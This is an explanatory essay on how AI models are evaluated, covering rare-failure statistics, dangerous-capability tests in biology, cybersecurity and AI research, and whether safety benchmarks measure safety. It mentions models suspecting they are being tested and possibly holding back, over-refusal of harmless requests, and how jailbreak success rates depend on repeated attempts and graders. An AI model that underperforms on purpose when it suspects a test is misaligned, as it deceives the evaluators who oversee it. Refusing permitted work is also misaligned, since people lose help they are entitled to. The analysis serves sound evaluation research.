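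Ordinary metrics summarise typical behaviour, which is what most users want to know. But when a capability is dangerous, one case in many thousands can matter more than all the others, and an average hides it. If a model gives a would-be attacker usable help once in 10,000 requests and responds safely to the rest, its average safety score is still 99.99%.

Most tests include too few trials to detect a low failure rate. Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it never gives usable help. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

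| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 97% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test. Over a million requests, it will fail about 100 times.

The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the ones in the test. People who want to misuse a model look for wordings that work and share them, so their success rate may be far higher than the rate the testers measured. The count doesn't measure how much harm each failure does, though 100 vague answers about a toxin may matter less than one complete set of instructions.

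### Someone who can try again

Someone misusing a model may be able to retry, which makes the best of many attempts (pass@k) more relevant than the average attempt. How much retrying helps depends on the time and materials each attempt takes and on whether the person can recognise success. A program can test thousands of possible exploits on a copy of some software overnight and detect immediately which ones work. A laboratory procedure can take weeks and use up scarce materials, and a novice may not notice that it has failed. The best of 100 attempts is therefore a reasonable metric for finding software flaws, but it would exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

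Averaging over people can also hide a dangerous capability. If access to a model doesn't help 99 novices but enables one to finish a dangerous project, the average success rate rises by one percentage point, which a small trial could easily miss.

### When a low score is not reassuring

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, such as by giving it better tools, more time, more attempts or extra training. If a model refuses 40% of the questions in a test and gets 70% of the others right, it scores 42%. A version trained not to refuse might score 70% with the same knowledge. Since an attacker may find a way around the refusals, the 70% score is the relevant one for a dangerous-capability threshold.

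If a test doesn't bring out a model's full ability, its score is a lower bound on that ability, apart from chance error. The bound can be far too low, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show, since they rose sharply with a different harness. The score may not be a lower bound at all if contamination, cheating or a lenient grader has raised it.

A model might also hold back if it recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Such suspicion gives evaluators another reason to doubt a low score, though it doesn't show that the model underperformed.

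Many tests of dangerous capabilities use a task that is easier than causing the real harm. A model that fails the task, even after testers have tried hard to draw out its best performance, probably isn't dangerous, but a model that passes may or may not be. Once new models pass every such task, the developer can no longer use these tests as evidence of safety and has to rely more on judgement until someone builds a harder one.

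### Biology on paper and at the laboratory bench

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% of them right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. A novice using o3 could apparently get written advice that was better than most specialists could give. But the novice would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the lab work.

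In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice from language models helps novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices either access to language models or ordinary internet resources. Both groups attempted the same tasks, which together modelled the steps of constructing a virus. The researchers registered the design in advance and used independent judges. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

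These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, so the trial provides little information about the size of any effect on the main outcome. By a standard approximation, the ratio of the two success rates could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The estimate is imprecise partly because the sequence was so difficult that few people finished it.

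More people succeeded at individual tasks, and these results lean instead towards a benefit from model access. Hong and colleagues combined them and estimated that access to a model made novices 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a large benefit.

Even a modest benefit could matter if it applied to every step of a long project. Someone with a 50% chance of success at each of five independent steps completes all five 3% of the time. If the chance at each step is 1.4 times as high, or 70%, they complete all five 17% of the time. The main outcome showed no such compounding, but there were only nine successes in total, which is hardly enough to rule it out.

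The trial is good evidence against treating a quiz score as a measure of laboratory skill, but it doesn't settle what later models can do. The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may explain procedures better or catch more of a novice's mistakes. People also get better at using language models. Even so, a higher quiz score for a newer model doesn't show that it provides the benefit missing in the trial. No public laboratory trial of this kind seems to have tested models from 2026.

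The trial also concerned novices, whereas Anthropic's higher threshold concerns people with more skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. One reason was that the model hadn't improved on several weaknesses that limit its ability to stand in for scarce experts, and that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

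Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 after people with access to the model worked on demanding scientific problems for up to 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter article on the system card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model.

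At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 7.5 times the 16 hours allowed, which suggests that the model saved a great deal of time. But no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may have helped people quickly write plans that would probably not work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The participants were also guessing what they would have done without help, and the programmers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about a similar question.

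Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but asks what result would have counted as reaching it. If that isn't decided in advance, each new model can be slightly better than the last and still be judged to fall short. A fixed score would make the decision easier to check, but it could also commit Anthropic to a number that later turns out to mean little.

### An attack on a simulated company

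Testers can measure the real danger more directly in cybersecurity, because software runs in a simulation much as it does outside. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a cyber range, a practice network on which a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in the first published runs, and in 6 of 10 in later runs.

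The apparent doubling is weak evidence of improvement. The 95% intervals are 11% to 60% for the first result and 31% to 83% for the second. Even if the true success rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. For a threshold, it matters more that the model could complete the attack at all, and three successes are enough to establish that under the test conditions.

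Those conditions were easier than a real attack in some respects. The range had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. If real defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, an intruder would get through all 32 steps only 19% of the time, so a 60% success rate in the simulation would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, it would fall to 43%. Defenders who respond to a failed attack may also make the next one harder, which would limit the value of retrying.

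But a criminal may not need a high success rate. At 12%, attacks on 100 similar companies would succeed about 12 times, and the attacker could choose the companies with the weakest defences. The simulation can't measure how often real organisations would notice this kind of attack.

Tests on real software avoid some of these problems but cover less of an attack. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark checks whether a model can find 1,829 already published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, and calls this a 10.2% relative increase. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed 10.4% of the vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 missed 18.7%, a 44% reduction in misses. A defender may care more about the reduction in misses, since a single remaining flaw can let an attacker in.

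The vulnerabilities were already public, so a model might have read about some of them during training. Work on current software is a useful check on this. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. That is a partner's statement in a product announcement, not a controlled comparison, but it concerns bugs that Mozilla still had to fix. Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and the same ability helps defenders.

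### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

A model that speeds up AI research could lead to every other dangerous capability arriving sooner. Anthropic tests for this by asking whether a model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to substitute for these staff, and that the company's internal measures did not show such a doubling.

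Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they might overstate Claude's share. A constant bias can't explain the rise, because if the models had always wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 5% instead of under 1%. But the bias could have grown if the models or the records they rated changed between February and August.

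Even an accurate measure of Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would raise the speedup, while the time people spend checking its work would lower it. The index and the finding of no sustained doubling can therefore both be right.

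Employees' estimates suggest a much larger effect. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that speedup applied to only half of the work behind a new model, the overall pace would be less than twice as fast. The figures also come from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had warned that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

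METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including unreleased models' scores, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Nearly twice as many index points a year means nearly twice the progress only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down.

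*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

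Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on how the pace changed during the year, which an average doesn't show. Two imaginary histories have the same average of 1.9. The last column counts only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

| Pace since October 2025, relative to before | Pace in October 2026 | Pace due to AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rose at once to 1.9 and stayed there | 1.9 | 1.7 |
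| Rose steadily from 1.0 to 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

AI has doubled the pace in the second history but not in the first. Even in the second, the doubling has lasted only a little under four months if AI's share was 80% throughout, so the decision also depends on how long a doubling must last to count as "sustained". METR's view that AI's contribution has grown over time favours something closer to the second history, but the interval is too wide to establish this.

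People who have studied the same evidence disagree about whether models have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seems to have been crossed. Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold.

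The positions on risk and on the threshold are compatible. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk is still low. Crossing it should prompt the company and outsiders to watch more closely what happens next.

Outsiders can't check the calculation. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic still controls the threshold, much of the data and what the public may see of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes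 to how the company defines its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, so a verdict from before August may not be comparable with a later one. McCandlish said in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy.

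## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Unlike tests for dangerous capabilities, safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, such as whether it repeats common misconceptions, relies on stereotypes or refuses to help a criminal. Developers treat a higher score as a sign of a safer model, but a model may also score higher because it has more knowledge or is better at interpreting the questions. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report progress on safety without having worked on safety.

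### Comparing safety scores with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this could happen. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the rescaled scores z that varies most from model to model:

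capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The squares of the weights w add up to 1. Each model's weighted score, a single number, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in all 12 sets of scores. It was −7.56 for a model with half a billion parameters and 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of the time.

Next, the team arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

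1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences between their ranks sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 0.8. Ren and colleagues repeated the calculation with training computation instead of the capability score, using the 21 models whose training computation they could estimate.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
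| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
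| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests worded to get round safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks were at least as closely correlated with general ability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues found correlations this strong for about half of the safety benchmarks they studied.

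A benchmark's name or purpose was a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlated with capability. AdvGLUE, for instance, tests robustness by adding typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to GLUE's language tasks. Its scores correlated with capability at 0.66, close to the 0.62 for the ordinary versions of the same tasks.

The metric mattered too. On the same MMLU questions, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while calibration error correlated with it at only 0.20. If c is the model's confidence in its answer and a is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score for that answer is

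average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first part of the Brier score is the squared calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, while an overconfident model that claims 99% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.10. Anyone using the Brier score to compare calibration would therefore call the overconfident model better calibrated.

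### What follows from a strong correlation

Suppose scores on a truthfulness test follow the trend 50 + 5 × capability score. One developer trains a larger model, which raises capability from 1 to 3 and the test score from 55 to 65. Another changes the training method, which raises the test score from 55 to 61 while capability stays at 1. The first developer can report the larger gain, but the trend predicts all of it. Only the second developer's gain is what Ren and colleagues call differential safety progress, an improvement in safety relative to general ability.

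The first developer's users still benefit from a more truthful model, even though a strong correlation makes a score a poor measure of safety research. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers move to problems that larger models won't solve on their own. That advice depends on how good the larger models become. A correlation of ranks can't show this, because the top-ranked model might still give false answers too often for medical use.

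The correlation could also arise because developers that can afford more computation do more safety training. But Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 0.70 among base models, which have had no chat training. This is evidence against safety training being the main explanation.

Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin flip would have a correlation near zero. The low correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for CrowS-Pairs runs from about −0.12 to 0.61, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related. The interval for TruthfulQA is 0.62 to 0.91, so the strong correlations are better established than the weak ones.

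A strongly negative correlation means that scores on the safety benchmark get consistently worse as models become more capable. Larger models know more about dangerous biology, so a developer can't improve a WMDP score by scaling. These results also show why a model that scores better on truthfulness isn't necessarily less risky overall, since the same increase in ability can make it more useful to someone planning harm.

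### Evidence from newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 publications, lists the *Safetywashing* finding among its reasons for caution about benchmarks but doesn't test it on newer models.

In a benchmark comparison by Desai and colleagues, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests of the same safety quality. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held in a separate analysis of the 26 models released after October 2024. Desai and colleagues didn't calculate Ren's capability score, so their results support the general pattern but can't confirm the individual figures.

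Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also refuses harmless ones. Giving each model separate ability levels for refusal and over-refusal improved predictions of its answers more than separating any other pair of qualities did. A high refusal score may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse requests.

*BenchMIRT*, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, also found a distinction between safety and ability. It analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Most tests of jailbreaks and harmful content followed the safety dimension. But in WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, only the harmful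 ones did. The harmless ones followed reasoning more closely, a difference that is hidden when results for both are averaged.

### A bias test with a trick question

Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford worked on both the Desai study and a study of translated safety tests. The technology site TecnoAndroid listed both for the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026. The Desai study's best-known example is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. One question is who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text.

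According to TecnoAndroid, Koyejo objects that a prejudiced model can pass by spotting the trick, and an unprejudiced model can fail by missing it. Suppose one model notices the missing information in 95% of such questions and follows the stereotype in the rest. Another notices it in 70% and otherwise guesses at random between the two people. The first has an accuracy of 95% and the second 70%, although only the first relies on stereotypes. BBQ also has a bias score, which reflects whether the errors follow stereotypes, but developers report accuracy more often.

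Desai and colleagues tested the objection by comparing how strongly BBQ accuracy correlated with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks. Its average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The other bias benchmarks agree poorly among themselves, so the result doesn't show that BBQ fails to match a trustworthy measure of bias.

Ren and colleagues' figures complicate the trick-question explanation. More capable models tended to do slightly worse on BBQ's ambiguous questions (a correlation of −0.37) but much better on the questions that supply the missing information (0.77). The link with reasoning may come largely from ordinary reading comprehension, or newer models may have become better at spotting the trick. Either way, choosing "not answerable" on a test is weak evidence of how a model would decide when that option doesn't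 exist, such as when choosing which of two applicants to interview.

Another bias test in the Desai study, DecodingTrust-Fair, has nearly the opposite problem. A model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and the test compares the share of high-income predictions across groups. A model that has learned more about existing inequality may predict larger differences and so appear more biased. This would explain why DecodingTrust-Fair scores correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks.

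### What an attack success rate depends on

Tests of refusal often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a tester gets the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The rate depends on the requests, the number of attempts at each one and the grader.

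Some requests that safety benchmarks label harmful are harmless. One published set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. If a fifth of a test's requests are harmless and a model answers all of those but only 5% of the harmful ones, its attack success rate is 24%.

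The number of attempts can matter even more. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for its own method and a single response for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any special wording. For 83% of the requests, at least one of 50 responses counted as a success. The study that created the requests had reported 31% for the same model, with one response per request. The two studies used different settings and graders, but repeated attempts alone could produce a gap this large.

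The grader adds its own errors. If a share α of attacks truly succeed, the expected rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the grader's recall and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. On the first, the grader has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, which gives a rate of 46%. On the second, it has 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The systems are equally safe and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the second looks much worse.

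False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 1% and the grader has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the expected measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes are false positives. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system. They don't object to testers who only want to find weaknesses, since one genuine success shows that a weakness exists.

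Even a well-designed test may not predict ordinary behaviour if the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it.

### Safety tests in translation

Most safety tests start out in English, so a failure in another language could come from the model, the language or the translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They used 315 prompts in ten languages and tested 61 configurations of 16 models, many of which differed only in how much randomness they allowed. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, which produced about 1.9 million responses. The chance of a safe response in their statistical model is

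σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely and δ adjusts it for the language. On the other side, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language, and τ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

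Suppose θ is 2, α is 1 and everything else is zero, so the model responds safely 88% of the time in English. A γ of 0.5 in Swahili lowers this to 82% for a typical prompt. If one prompt also has a τ of 1.5, its rate falls to 50%, which suggests that the prompt or its translation needs checking.

TecnoAndroid describes safeguards as weaker outside English, which earlier research had also found. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Grok's average failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding explained little of this difference, since only about 2% of Grok's responses showed that it had misunderstood the prompt. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English. The configurations aren't independent, though, so these counts reflect particular model families more than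 models in general.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Average τ was 0.58 for those 40 and 0.13 for good translations. A bad translation can therefore matter a great deal for one prompt while hardly affecting the overall result. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it. Some well-translated prompts also had a high τ. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found cultural or conceptual mismatches, such as references to American institutions, in 12.

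Zhang and colleagues also found that models which refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. This finding and the weak agreement between refusal benchmarks in the Desai study can both be true, because Zhang and colleagues compared kinds of harm within a single test, with the same format and grader throughout. Desai and colleagues compared separate tests, whose agreement depends partly on whether they share a format.

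People agreed with the automatic grader on 93% to 97% of a sample of responses, so grading errors could explain some of the small difference in failure rates between the DeepSeek configurations (2.9% to 3.0%) and the GPT configurations (4.2% to 6.6%). Errors of this size can't explain why Grok's highest rate, 28.1%, is so far above theirs.

### What developers publish

Buyers and regulators can compare safety scores only if developers publish them. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as safety, fairness and security, "remains spotty". According to AI News, most entries in the report's table of these benchmarks are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of them, and only GPT-5.2 had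 a result for StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreak resistance.

A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its model, because companies also run private tests and publish results on benchmarks that the table doesn't track. But outsiders can't use those results to compare models from different companies. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* adds that the published results on harmful output, bias and misuse have no consistent structure.

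Filling in the table would help only if the benchmarks measured something useful. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Publishing it for more models would fill more of the table, but readers would learn little about bias. Refusal and over-refusal scores would be more informative if developers published them together, because a model that declines every request gets full marks for refusal but fails on over-refusal.
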